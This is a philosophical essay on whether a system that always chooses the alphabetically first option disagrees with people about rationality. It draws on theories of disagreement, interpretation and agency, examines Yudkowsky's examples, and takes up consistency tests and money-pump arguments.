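# Whether agents with radically different decision procedures disagree about rationality

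## What it means to disagree about rationality

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options when their outcomes are uncertain. People who favour different decision rules argue about which of them is rational. Some systems, real or imagined, choose by rules so different from all of these that an observer cannot easily tell whether they hold a rival view of rationality or merely behave differently. The answer depends largely on what disagreement is. The question belongs partly to decision theory and partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what people are doing when they judge something good, right or rational.

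Someone offers Ruth one of two lottery tickets. The ticket called Amber gives a 10 per cent chance of $100, and the ticket called Violet gives an 80 per cent chance of $50. Ruth takes Violet. A system given the same offer takes Amber, because it always takes the option whose description comes first in alphabetical order, whatever the consequences. This alphabetical chooser is an example from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ruth calls its choice irrational. What would have to be true of the system for it to disagree with her?

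### Procedures and standards

Ruth can back her complaint with a calculation. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a dollar counts as one unit of value, the tickets compare as follows:

Amber: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
Violet: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40

Value need not be proportional to money. A traveller who needs exactly $100 for the last bus home may have almost no use for $50, which would make Amber the better option for her. She would then make the same choice as the alphabetical chooser while applying Ruth's test.

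Ruth may have glanced at "80 per cent" and taken the ticket without doing the multiplication. Her decision procedure, the process by which she actually selects an option, is therefore distinct from her standard of rationality, the test by which she judges a choice rational. A shopper who takes the alphabetically first of forty equally good jams to save time is using the alphabetical chooser's procedure, but her standard may be the same as Ruth's, because the jams are equally good and her time is worth something. If she were offered Amber and Violet, she would stop choosing alphabetically. The alphabetical chooser always chooses alphabetically, and it is far from obvious that it has a standard at all, meaning a test that it would apply to its own choices and that those choices could fail.

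People who clearly have standards of rationality still disagree about them. Schwarz, a philosopher who writes on decision theory, lists several alleged counterexamples to the rule of maximising expected utility, including the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes and Amartya Sen's polite guest, who prefers the second-largest slice of cake. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* concerns a different dispute. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, so if people who choose in a certain way end up rich, their way of choosing is rational. Schwarz replies that in some set-ups the people who end up rich are the irrational ones, because each of them passed up a guaranteed extra thousand dollars at the moment of choice. The two sides agree about who gets what but apply different tests of rationality, so their disagreement is clearly about rationality.

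### Differing and disagreeing

The fact that Ruth took one ticket and the system took the other does not by itself show that they disagree. Most of a river's water may flow left around an island while a canoeist steers right. Even if we say the river "chose" the left channel, it does not disagree with her about the best route, because it has no view on the matter.

MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, distinguishes being in disagreement, which is a state, from having a disagreement, which is an activity. The state is what matters here, and observing whether two agents are arguing does not help to identify it. The ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians were in disagreement about whether to burn or bury the dead before any traveller told either people about the other. Two friends who agree on everything at issue can still have a disagreement, through a misunderstanding or because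 one of them is playing devil's advocate. Similarly, Ruth might lecture the alphabetical chooser for an hour without being in disagreement with it.

On the simplest account, disagreement is a conflict of beliefs. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* surveys, called this disagreement in belief. Two people disagree in this way when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when one spouse thinks their wedding anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. If the alphabetical chooser believed that Amber pays out more often, it would disagree with Ruth about the lottery, and a look at the printed odds would end the disagreement. To disagree with her about rationality, it would need to believe that taking Amber is the rational thing to do, and to mean by "rational" what Ruth means. If it meant something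 else, their dispute would be only verbal and would disappear once they stopped using one word in two senses. The chooser's behaviour gives no evidence of either the belief or the shared meaning.

Stevenson thought that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief, where an attitude is a state of being for or against something. Suppose two friends want to dine together, but one wants to go somewhere with music and the other somewhere quiet. They may agree on all the facts and still disagree, in an ordinary sense, about where to eat. Stevenson thought this kind of disagreement was essential to moral disputes. A union and a company may come to agree on every figure about wages and profits and still quarrel because they want different things.

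Stevenson sometimes added that at least one party must want to change the other's attitude. The philosopher Michael Ridge objected that people can disagree without knowing of each other's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy plausibly replies that Stevenson was describing the activity of disagreeing, not the state of being in disagreement. Without the added condition, disagreement requires only two attitudes that cannot both be satisfied.

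By that measure, Ruth and the alphabetical chooser do not conflict. She wants Violet, it picks Amber, and each can have its own ticket. Similarly, in MacFarlane's example, Meg wants only the frosting of a cupcake and Peg wants only the cake. Ruth and the chooser would conflict if there were only one ticket between them, or if Ruth also wanted the chooser to take Violet. Even then, they would conflict over who gets which ticket, as two people with the same standard of rationality can.

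Ruth's complaint seems to be about more than her own ticket. She has an answer to the question of what to do when facing Amber and Violet, whoever is facing them, and the alphabetical chooser's conduct looks like another answer to the same question. A conflict between two such answers is a disagreement in plan, a notion that Allan Gibbard developed from Stevenson's. This notion fits the exchange better than a clash of wants does, but it requires the system to have a plan, not just a regular pattern of behavior.

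Several studies suggest that people count a clash of plans as disagreement even when no clash of beliefs lies behind it. In *Disagreement without belief*, Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021) gave two hundred people a story about Buba and Kiki, who live in a community that despises indecision. Whenever two options seem equally good, they pick one arbitrarily and form an intention to act on it, without changing their view that the options are equal. They have agreed to spend the evening together, but Buba picks a film, Kiki picks a restaurant, and each refuses anything else. The experimenters excluded respondents who had misread the story, including the few who thought that Buba and Kiki had changed their view of the options. Of the rest, 80 per cent said that the two disagree. The figure hardly changed when respondents had the option of reporting some tension short of disagreement. In *It's common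 sense*, Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023) report two preregistered studies that support the same conclusion. *Disagreement judgements capture more than differences in beliefs* uses predictive modelling, with a sample of 238, to reach the conclusion in its title.

Surveys of this kind establish how English speakers use a word, and Shemmer and Bex-Priestley concede that ordinary usage could turn out to be confused. But the story of Buba and Kiki also shows that a clash of intentions, even a stubborn one, is not enough for a disagreement about rationality. They disagree about what to do that evening, but they share the same standard, and each regards the other's pick as exactly as good as their own.

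### Two sets of attitudes in one head

A more revealing test is to imagine one person holding both parties' attitudes. MacFarlane calls an attitude noncotenable with someone's own when she could not coherently adopt it without giving up something she already holds. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 disagrees in this sense with one who puts it at 0.8, though both expect rain. *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence* (Worsnip 2019) develops a similar idea into a general account, on which, roughly, two people disagree when it would be incoherent for one person to hold both their attitudes. *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists* (Bernard 2025) proposes a related account, on which normative judgments disagree when they cannot jointly bring about mental states in a particular agent.

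Ruth intends to take Violet. If she also intended to take Amber, she would have two plans for one choice and could carry out only one. Standards for choosing can conflict in the same way. Ruth thinks that an option's consequences determine whether to take it. If she also believed that alphabetical order determines this, whatever the consequences, she would be in conflict with herself in nearly every choice. So if the alphabetical chooser has a standard, it disagrees with Ruth about rationality.

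The conclusion depends on that "if", and Worsnip's work on coherence suggests a way to examine it. According to Worsnip's *What is (In)coherence?*, states are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them together is disposed, once fully aware of doing so, to give up at least one. Suppose an engineer gives the alphabetical chooser a second rule that tells it to take Violet. A person who notices that she intends to follow both rules feels some pressure to drop one. If nothing like this happens in the machine, and whichever rule fires first moves the arm, then its states are not the kind that can be incoherent together, and Ruth would have nothing there to disagree with.

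Fink argues in *What (in)coherence is not* that the definition cannot be used to assess every combination of attitudes, and that it counts an agent as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. If Fink is right, the definition needs repair, but we can still ask whether the machine would give up any of its attitudes.

Worsnip also argues that whether two subjects disagree depends on a normative question, whether their attitudes are jointly incoherent, even though it looks like a purely descriptive matter. This is harmless in most disputes but awkward in disputes about rationality, because coherence is one of the things that standards of rationality govern. Ruth finds the combined attitudes incoherent by her own standards, but a sufficiently strange system might find nothing wrong with them. Worsnip's definition partly avoids this problem because it depends on how the states behave, not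 on whose standard is correct.

Noncotenability also covers cases that hardly seem like conflict. If Andy believes "I am eating a sandwich" and David believes "I am not eating a sandwich", neither can adopt the other's belief without giving up his own, yet both may be right. MacFarlane therefore adds a stronger kind of disagreement, in which the two views cannot both be accurate.

Suppose we grant that the alphabetical chooser judges Amber to be the rational choice. Whether its judgment is incompatible with Ruth's depends on what makes such judgments true. If rationality is as objective as the age of the earth, one of them is wrong. If "rational" is short for "rational by my standard", both can be right, and they don't disagree. MacFarlane's account of "tasty" lies between these views. Applied to "rational", it would make the truth of a judgment depend on the standard of whoever is assessing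 it. Ruth would find her judgment accurate and the system's inaccurate, and the system would find the reverse. Each judgment would be accurate by its holder's standard, but the two would never both be accurate from the same standpoint. MacFarlane concedes that this kind of disagreement is less robust than disagreement about plain matters of fact, because one side can make the other retract only by changing the other's perspective. Ruth would therefore have to change the system's standard, since no amount of information about lotteries would make it retract.

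Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, set a condition for disagreement that the alphabetical chooser is likely to fail. People disagree only if they share a project and, given that project, their differing attitudes imply that at least one of them has reason to change. Ruth and the alphabetical chooser, each holding its own ticket, share no project. Putting the chooser on a committee that raises money for a new roof would not create one, because the chooser is not using its ticket to try to raise money or do anything else. The theory explains well why nobody disagrees with a river. It has more trouble with the Greeks and the Indians, who would need to have shared a project despite living a continent apart.

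### Argument and other causes of change

Suppose Ruth decides to get the system to take Violet. She could reason with it, threaten it, or rewire it, and if it were a person she could use a drug. An argument is an attempt to change a mind by offering considerations it can weigh as reasons. Reprogramming, which includes drugging as well as rewiring, changes what a system does without engaging its weighing of reasons.

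Stevenson set aside force and bribery, which need no words, and divided the verbal ways of changing attitudes into giving reasons and "persuasion", which works by emotive words, metaphor, intonation or repetition. He counted as a reason any statement of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt objected that some facts move people without being relevant. For example, a man might turn against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson replied that calling such a fact irrelevant is a judgment about what ought to move the man, whereas he was only describing what does.

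That answer suits a description of how attitudes change, but it is too loose to exclude the alphabetical chooser. If someone renames the Violet ticket "Aardvark" and tells the system, the system picks that ticket. A true statement has changed its choice, much as a coin of the right size changes what a vending machine does. To treat a fact as a reason, a hearer must be able to weigh it against other facts and reconsider the choice if the fact no longer seems to support it.

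Threats are a mixed case. If someone threatens to fine Ruth $60 for taking Violet, the ticket's expected utility falls from 40 to −20, and she takes Amber. She weighs the threat as a reason for acting, but it changes her situation without changing her standard of rationality. She still thinks Violet would be the better ticket without the fine. The alphabetical chooser takes Amber with or without the threat.

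The distinction between argument and rewiring matters because rewiring the system to take Violet would give no evidence that Ruth was right. Similar work on Ruth's brain might have made her choose alphabetically. An argument can also succeed for bad reasons, but the party who hears it can test it and reject it. Argument has a smaller role in some other disagreements. MacFarlane notes that in disputes of taste, people point out facts about the food, much as they would offer premises, but they hope to change what the other person likes, not what that person believes. Buba and Kiki have even less basis for argument, since neither thinks their own option is better.

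Being an agent, disagreeing, and being open to argument therefore do not always occur together, and each system with a strange decision procedure raises three questions. Is it an agent, which chooses in a way that the river does not? Does it disagree with us about rationality, rather than just about the odds, the ticket or the meaning of a word? And could an argument change how it chooses, or would someone have to rewire it?

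## A chooser that always takes the alphabetically first option

The alphabetical chooser occupies two paragraphs of a much longer work. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposes a new theory of choice, and he prepares for it by asking how a person could come to see her own way of choosing as mistaken. His main example is Abby, who alphabetises only when she faces exactly four options and otherwise weighs consequences much as we do. He then imagines a system that alphabetises every time, even when the options are decision theories, and calls it "broken beyond repair". His claims about it come to six steps:

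1. Given a choice among decision theories, the system takes "alphabetical decision theory", because that name comes before "causal decision theory" and "evidential decision theory", the two main rival accounts of how to maximise expected utility.
2. Its choices and ours are not imperfect approximations of a common target.
3. So the difference between its choices and ours is not a disagreement about what is wise, right or rational.
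4. The system has no idea of a relation between selecting a decision and the consequences of that decision.
5. So nothing that we usually regard as an argument can affect it.
6. To call it an "agent" therefore begs the question.

Yudkowsky puts the point about consequences last, but most of the other claims lean on it.

The system's preference for its own theory follows from its rule and the three names. Step 2, the claim that it has no target in common with us, is plausible but only asserted. Suppose two butchers guess the weight of an ox, one at 540 kilograms and the other at 560. A scale can show which of them came closer. A machine that counts the letters in the farmer's name and multiplies by a hundred isn't guessing the weight at all, so it doesn't count as a third, worse guesser. The alphabetical chooser resembles the machine, but we know this only because Yudkowsky has stipulated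 how it works. Someone who saw only its choices might take it for a very poor judge of lotteries.

The lack of a common target does not rule out disagreement (step 3). By MacFarlane's and Worsnip's tests, Ruth and the chooser disagree as long as the chooser has some standard of rationality, however foreign. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the chooser has no standard at all, and the fact that it is foreign does not show that it lacks one.

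The claim that the system has no idea of consequences (step 4) goes slightly beyond the stipulation, which guarantees only that consequences never affect what the system selects. We could build a version that prints an accurate forecast of each option's consequences and then takes the alphabetically first option anyway. Facts about consequences would still not affect its choice, so neither would most arguments about what to choose. But it would have the idea of consequences that Yudkowsky says is missing, and it would look a little more like something with a view of its own.

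The chooser's immunity to argument (step 5) follows if every argument about what to choose appeals to consequences. But some arguments appeal to consistency, and whether the chooser could be faulted on that ground is a separate question. The remark about the word "agent" (step 6) is more a warning than a conclusion, because the passage contains no test of agency.

Yudkowsky is not entirely consistent about this system. Earlier in the same work, he imagines an alphabetiser pleading that Nature hates rationalists, because in most real problems the best option is not the alphabetically first one. The system in the six steps cannot make this plea. An alphabetiser that could make it would have noticed that it does badly and would mind. It would already have the idea that its decisions affect its results, and we could probably argue with it.

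### Changing the chooser by changing a name

Yudkowsky suggests a way to repair the chooser. Someone could propose that it switch to "Abby's decision theory", and it would presumably accept because "Abby's" comes before "alphabetical". It would then weigh consequences except when it had exactly four options, and people could try to argue it out of that exception. Yudkowsky calls the switch reprogramming and counts only the later steps as arguments.

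He seems right that this is reprogramming, although nobody opens the machine and the chooser makes the switch by its own rule, as it makes every other choice. The merits of Abby's theory play no part in the switch. If a prankster offered "Abacus decision theory", which requires taking the option with the worst expected outcome, the chooser would prefer it to Abby's. The repair also depends on how the helper words the offer. The chooser adopts Abby's theory if the options are "Adopt Abby's decision theory" and "Keep alphabetical decision theory", but it stays as it is if they are "Keep alphabetical decision theory" and "Switch to Abby's decision theory".

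The remedy also conflicts with Yudkowsky's ninth footnote, earlier in the work. There he remarks that an alphabetiser would be wise, in the long run, to choose some other philosophy, but that unfortunately "there is no decision theory that comes before 'alphabetical'". He concludes that the alphabetiser is reflectively consistent, meaning that its decision procedure selects itself when used to choose among procedures. This is true if the only options are the alphabetical, causal and evidential theories, but not if "Abby's decision theory" is added, because that comes before "alphabetical".

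The chooser can switch theories even if we don't add one to the list. If we call its procedure "the dictionary rule", "causal" comes first on the original list of three, and the chooser becomes a causal decision theorist. The same can happen if we describe the theories by their content instead of their names. Yudkowsky words the causal procedure as "Choose the action whose anticipated causal consequences have maximal expected utility". If we word the chooser's own procedure in the same style, as "Choose the first action in alphabetical order", the causal procedure comes first because "action" precedes "first" alphabetically.

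So the chooser's reflective consistency depends on what people call its options. An agent can also be consistent under reflection by valuing its procedure so highly for its own sake that no payoff could justify giving it up, which Yudkowsky calls trivial. The alphabetical chooser's consistency is weaker still, because it would give up its procedure for nothing if somebody renamed the procedure so that it no longer came first. An agent's approval of its own procedure proves little in any case, and it proves even less when it depends on a name.

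### Is the chooser inconsistent?

People often show that a choice rule is irrational by finding a contradiction in it, but this is surprisingly hard to do with the alphabetical chooser. Suppose a hundred possible options, each with a unique and permanent label, are ranked in alphabetical order. The ranking is complete because one of any two different labels always comes first. It is also transitive. If Amber comes before Olive and Olive comes before Violet, then Amber comes before Violet.

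We can even give the chooser a utility function. Assign 100 to the option with the earliest label, 99 to the next, and so on down to 1. From any menu of these options, the chooser takes the one with the highest number:

choice from a menu = the option x on the menu with the largest u(x), where u(x) = 101 − (alphabetical position of x)

Formally, then, the chooser is a maximiser.

Economists call the ranking of options that someone's choices display her revealed preference, whatever goes on in her head. The alphabetical chooser passes their standard test of whether choices are consistent, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which states that if a chooser takes x when y is available, it never takes y when x is available. If it takes Amber from a menu that includes Violet, then "Amber" comes before "Violet", and adding options to the menu can't reverse that order. The chooser also satisfies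 a principle that Yudkowsky uses to criticise Abby: if she would take A from some set of options and prefers A to B, then adding B to the set should not stop her from taking A. Abby, who alphabetises less thoroughly, violates this principle when the new option brings the total to four.

This clean record depends on the labels staying the same. Yudkowsky illustrates Abby's quirk with four lotteries. We can offer the same four to the alphabetical chooser in several languages, starting each description with the percentage written out in words.

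| Lottery | Expected value | English | Spanish | Hungarian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% chance of $100 | $8 | eight | ocho | nyolc | osiem |
| 50% chance of $1,000 | $500 | fifty | cincuenta | ötven | pięćdziesiąt |
| 90% chance of $10,000 | $9,000 | ninety | noventa | kilencven | dziewięćdziesiąt |
| 10% chance of $10 | $1 | ten | diez | tíz | dziesięć |
| What the chooser takes | | eight ($8) | cincuenta ($500) | kilencven ($9,000) | dziesięć ($1) |

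When the options are written in English, the chooser picks the 8 per cent lottery over the 50 per cent one. In Spanish it does the reverse. It picks the best lottery in Hungarian and the worst in Polish. If we treat them as choices between lotteries, the English and Spanish choices together violate the weak axiom.

The choices are consistent if we treat them as choices between labels. "Eight" and "ocho" are different strings, and a single alphabetical order covers both menus: cincuenta, diez, eight, fifty, ninety, noventa, ocho, ten. The chooser takes whichever available label comes first in that order. Whether it is consistent therefore depends on whether we say that it chose between lotteries or between words.

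Yudkowsky avoids the difficulty in one place by supposing "some fixed algorithm for describing options in English sentences". If every lottery has one official English description, the chooser is consistent about lotteries too. It will always take the $8 lottery over the $9,000 one, and all of Ruth's reasons for calling the system irrational still apply.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued that this is a general problem. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". In his view, nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Economists and decision theorists often lay down consistency conditions as though choices alone could satisfy or break them, so his view challenges much established theory. Sen (2012) answers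 yes to the question in his title, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* Outlook India's review of his book *Rationality and Freedom*, titled *Some Choice Adjectives*, says that a person may be "consistently moronic". Someone can also break a consistency condition and still be perfectly sensible.

Sen's example of a polite guest shows how sensible choices can violate the weak axiom. The guest likes to take the second-largest slice of cake. If her host offers a medium slice and a small one, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. She has now taken small over medium and medium over small, which violates the axiom, but anyone who knows about table manners can see that she is doing the same sensible thing both times.

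A defender of the weak axiom can reply that we have described her options badly. Taking a medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is a different act from taking it when a larger one is there. Once we separate these acts, her choices no longer conflict. The reply works, but it concedes most of Sen's point. We have to know what she cares about to describe the options properly, and her choices do not reveal that the relative size of the slice matters to her while the colour of the plate, say, does not.

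The alphabetical chooser's record across the four languages is terrible if its aim is money, but perfect if its aim is to take whatever has the earliest label. When Ruth calls its choice of Amber irrational, she is judging it by her own aim, which it may not share.

After seeing enough offers in enough languages, an observer could be nearly certain that the system follows labels and not payoffs, because the label hypothesis would predict every choice and the money hypothesis hardly any. But, as with the river, knowing what the system's behaviour follows does not yet show that it has an aim.

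### Draining the chooser of its money

Another way to show that a choice rule is faulty is to make money from whoever uses it. A swindler could offer the alphabetical chooser two options each morning, "Agree to pay $10" and "Decline". "Agree" comes before "Decline", so the chooser pays. If it starts with $1,000, it has no money left after a hundred mornings.

This looks like a familiar kind of argument in decision theory, in which someone exploits a person whose preferences conflict. Yudkowsky gives an example based on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, yet many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. These preferences conflict because a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 is the same as a 34 per cent chance of playing the 33-in-34 gamble.

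To exploit someone with these preferences, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die at noon and ends the game if it shows more than 34. If the game continues, a switch determines at 12:05 whether the player receives a certain $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500. The switch starts at the certain payment. Before noon, the player is comparing a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, she is comparing the gamble with a certain $2,400, so she pays another penny to move the switch back, and has spent two cents to return it to where it started.

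The player has a reason to reconsider because she wanted the money. She paid each penny to get something she preferred, and the two payments together got her nothing. She can see by the standards she already has that something has gone wrong.

The alphabetical chooser loses far more, but its loss does not involve a conflict of this kind. The swindler makes the same offer every morning and gets the same answer, without having to lead the chooser through a cycle of trades or wait for its preferences to reverse. A donor who gives away her whole fortune also ends up poor through consistent choices, though she wants the money to achieve something. The chooser's empty account would be a failure by its own standard only if it wanted to keep the money, and nothing in its rule suggests that it did.

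To check whether the loss gives the chooser a reason to change, we can add a third option, "Abandon the alphabetical rule". The chooser takes it immediately, before it has lost any money. If the swindler words the same option as "Give up the alphabetical rule", the chooser never takes it, even when it is down to its last $10, because "Agree" comes first. Its losses make no difference in either case. A benefactor could enrich the chooser just as easily by offering "Accept $10" and "Decline", and the chooser would have no more reason to be pleased with its rule than it now has to regret it.

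The losses do give other people reasons to act. If the chooser manages Ruth's savings, she should replace it at once. But she would be acting on her own standard, and would have no argument that might lead the chooser to agree.

### Maximisers who alphabetise for a reason

Yudkowsky describes two other characters who sometimes choose alphabetically, and both care about consequences. One is Gloria, whom he constructs to do as well as possible on problems where the payoff depends on what one decides and not on how one decides. Gloria calculates the expected utility of each possible decision and picks the one with the highest. Yudkowsky says that her method of breaking ties is unimportant, so he has her choose alphabetically between tied options.

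Like the shopper with the forty jams, Gloria uses the alphabet only to choose between options that are equally good by her standard. She would therefore take the 90 per cent chance of $10,000 in English, Spanish, Hungarian and Polish. Relabelling can change her choice only when options tie, and then she loses nothing by it. She would refuse the swindler's offer, because paying $10 for nothing is worse than keeping the $10.

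The other character is harder to tell apart from the alphabetical chooser. In a problem called the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligent being offers a parent two boxes, A containing $1,000 and B containing $2,000. It announces that it will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by taking whichever box comes first alphabetically. The being reads her thoughts, so she cannot save the child by working out that box A is the safe choice and then taking it. She must choose by the alphabet, without considering the consequences.

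Yudkowsky thinks a human parent might be unable to save her daughter, since people cannot stop themselves from thinking about what will happen. He therefore supposes that the parent is an artificial intelligence who can rewrite her own source code. She normally maximises expected utility, but she adds an exception: if she faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on 3 July 2109, she will take the alphabetically first box without calculating anything. When the time comes, she takes box A and gives up $1,000, and her daughter lives.

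She prefers another procedure to her own when she chooses to rewrite herself, so her original procedure is reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky does not count this against maximising expected utility, saying he would think less of any procedure that refused to modify itself in such desperate circumstances. He also does not think the case shows that alphabetising is more rational. In a milder version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars only if a predictor expects the person to choose by alphabetising. Alphabetisers then reliably do better than maximisers, but only because the predictor favours one way of thinking over others.

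Yudkowsky had made the same point in an earlier blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, with a superbeing that rewards people only if they choose an option because it comes last alphabetically. He thinks a fair test of rationality has to reward people for what they decide, whatever method they use. On such a test, a maximiser who knows the payoffs can do as well as the alphabetiser even when the alphabetically first option is best, because she can work out which option is best and take it.

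At half past seven on that July morning, the parent and the alphabetical chooser would both take box A without calculating, and warning them about the consequences would have no effect. Immunity to argument at the moment of choice therefore does not show that a system has no standard of rationality. The parent made herself immune for an hour because she expected it to save her daughter. If someone had convinced her on 2 July that the threat was a hoax, she would not have changed her code. The alphabetical chooser would have taken box A whatever anyone told it beforehand, unless someone changed the labels.

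## Whether the alphabetical chooser is an agent

Yudkowsky doesn't give a test for whether the alphabetical chooser is an agent, but other writers do. We might ask whether we can make sense of the chooser's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects, or whether it has any goals for its actions to serve. These tests give different results for some systems. Whether the chooser is an agent matters because something that isn't an agent can't hold a rival view of rationality.

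### Beliefs and desires we can make sense of

Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have mistaken it for a yawl, but if she has good eyes and a clear view, she probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you. Davidson (1973) uses this example in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* to illustrate a general problem. What people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe, but a listener hears only the words. A listener who doesn't know their language at all can't work out what they mean without assuming something about what they believe.

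Davidson argues that we can start interpreting speakers only by assuming that they are right about most things and matching their sentences with circumstances in which those sentences would be true. Philosophers call this policy charity, a misleading name for something that Davidson says "is forced on us". In his view, the policy makes disagreement possible. You can suspect your companion of a mistake about a yawl only because you and she agree about boats, masts and water.

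Choices raise the same problem as sentences, since what a system chooses depends on both what it wants and what it believes it will get. The chooser might take Amber because it wants money and falsely believes that Amber pays better, or because it wants labels that come early in the alphabet and reads them correctly. The money interpretation fails once we offer the same lotteries in several languages, because the chooser's beliefs about which lottery pays better would have to change with the language. The principle of charity favours the label interpretation, on which the chooser never makes a mistake.

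On this interpretation, the chooser is perfectly rational and has an unusual desire. But the interpretation is very thin, because it consists of that one desire and some beliefs about spelling. Davidson notes that speech requires many finely discriminated beliefs and intentions, and even a person who silently wants a ticket also believes that tickets can get lost, that somebody else might take this one, and that owning it is different from looking at it. Nothing in the chooser's behaviour supports attributing any such belief to it. Ruth therefore lacks the background of agreement she would need to attribute a particular mistake to it, least of all a mistake about what is rational.

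Davidson later argued that nobody decides whether to accept the basic principles of rationality, because anyone able to decide anything already has them. If he is right, no agent can disagree with us about those principles. An apparent exception would be either a reasoner who shares them but has some odd opinions, or something that does not reason.

A critic can object that this makes human understanding the measure of all minds. There might be creatures whose thoughts no human could interpret, and our failure to interpret them would be due to our own limits. Davidson considers a very short reply, that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He thinks the conclusion is true but needs more support, because on its own it amounts to stipulating that every language must be translatable into a familiar one.

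Davidson's longer argument concerns truth. Speakers with a wholly alien way of thinking would need a language whose sentences were mostly true but untranslatable. We understand that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To state the same condition for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß", we have to translate it. Davidson thinks that we cannot understand truth in a language without relying on translation. If he is right, we do not know what it would mean for these speakers' untranslatable sentences to be mostly true.

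Davidson also considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

That seems too quick. Suppose the Saturnian orders goods from the Plutonians, tells us each time what will arrive, and is right a thousand times in a row. We would have good evidence that the Plutonians speak, even if we could not follow a word. A defender of Davidson can fairly reply that we would then understand a little Plutonian, since we would know which noises order an engine. But that leaves the defender with a more modest view. Perhaps we could never recognise a mind that we could not interpret at all, but there might be minds that we could interpret only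 in small part. Our inability to recognise a mind also does not prove that there isn't one.

In any case, the objection does little to show that the alphabetical chooser is an agent. An uninterpretable alien would do things we could not explain, whereas we can explain everything the chooser does because we know the rule that produces it.

### When a goal helps to predict

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and if we gain something by doing so. He called this strategy the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess programs. They cannot follow the calculations, but they can expect the program to protect its queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett also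 gives the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we gain nothing from the strategy because we knew that already.

The alphabetical chooser resembles the lectern. We can say that it wants the earliest label, believes that "Amber" is the earliest, and will therefore take Amber. We can also say that it sorts the labels and takes the first. We would predict the same choices from either description, so attributing wants and beliefs to the chooser doesn't help us predict anything more.

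Something can have a complete mechanical description and still be an agent. A good enough physicist might in principle predict everything Ruth does from the state of her brain and surroundings. Dennett argues that Martians who could do this to all of us might predict every finger movement with which a stockbroker places an order, yet not see that he could have placed the same order by telephone with the same effect on the market. The Martians need the idea of an order to see what the different movements have in common. The chooser's behaviour also has a pattern that a purely physical description would leave out, since it takes Amber whether the label is in blue ink or black. But the sorting rule already captures that pattern in one short sentence.

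A system that has a goal still has it when we describe the system without the word "want". Davidson imagines that, as Minister of Scientific Language, he tells people to talk about physiological states instead of emotions and intentions. He points out that the new phrases might simply play the role of the old ones. An engineer who obeyed the minister might describe a machine that enters "state 14" when it sees an early label, fetches a ladder if the label is out of reach, and leaves state 14 once it has the label. "State 14" would mean much the same as wanting the label. The engineer would need no such state, under any name, to describe the alphabetical chooser.

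### Swapping the payoffs and the labels

Unlike the alphabetical chooser, the ladder-fetching machine responds to what its actions will achieve. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of difference to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of selecting actions) if their actions affected the world differently. They wanted a formal definition because people who use causal models to study the safety of machine-learning systems often just assume which things are agents, and a wrong assumption can spoil the analysis.

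Suppose that Ruth and the chooser each face two labelled buttons, and that we always tell them truthfully how much each button pays.

| Set-up | Left button | Right button | Ruth presses | The chooser presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Amber, $10 | Violet, $40 | right | left |
| Payoffs swapped | Amber, $40 | Violet, $10 | left | left |
| Labels swapped instead | Violet, $10 | Amber, $40 | right | right |

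When we swap the payoffs, only Ruth changes buttons, which is what we would expect of an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition. When we restore the payoffs and swap the labels, only the chooser changes buttons. It has responded only to a new label, since the right-hand button still pays $40 as it did before.

A defender of the chooser could say that swapping the labels does change what its actions achieve. If it wants to press the button with the alphabetically earliest label, pressing the left button gave it what it wanted before the swap but not after. To answer this objection, we need to change what the buttons do without changing their labels. Suppose each button delivers a ticket with the same name as the button. We then rewire them so that the Amber button delivers the Violet ticket and vice versa, and we announce the change.

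The alphabetical chooser keeps pressing Amber after the rewiring. A label collector, a system that wants to own the ticket with the earliest label, would press Violet once it learned of the rewiring, because that button now delivers the Amber ticket. Before the rewiring, nobody could have told the two systems apart by watching which buttons they pressed.

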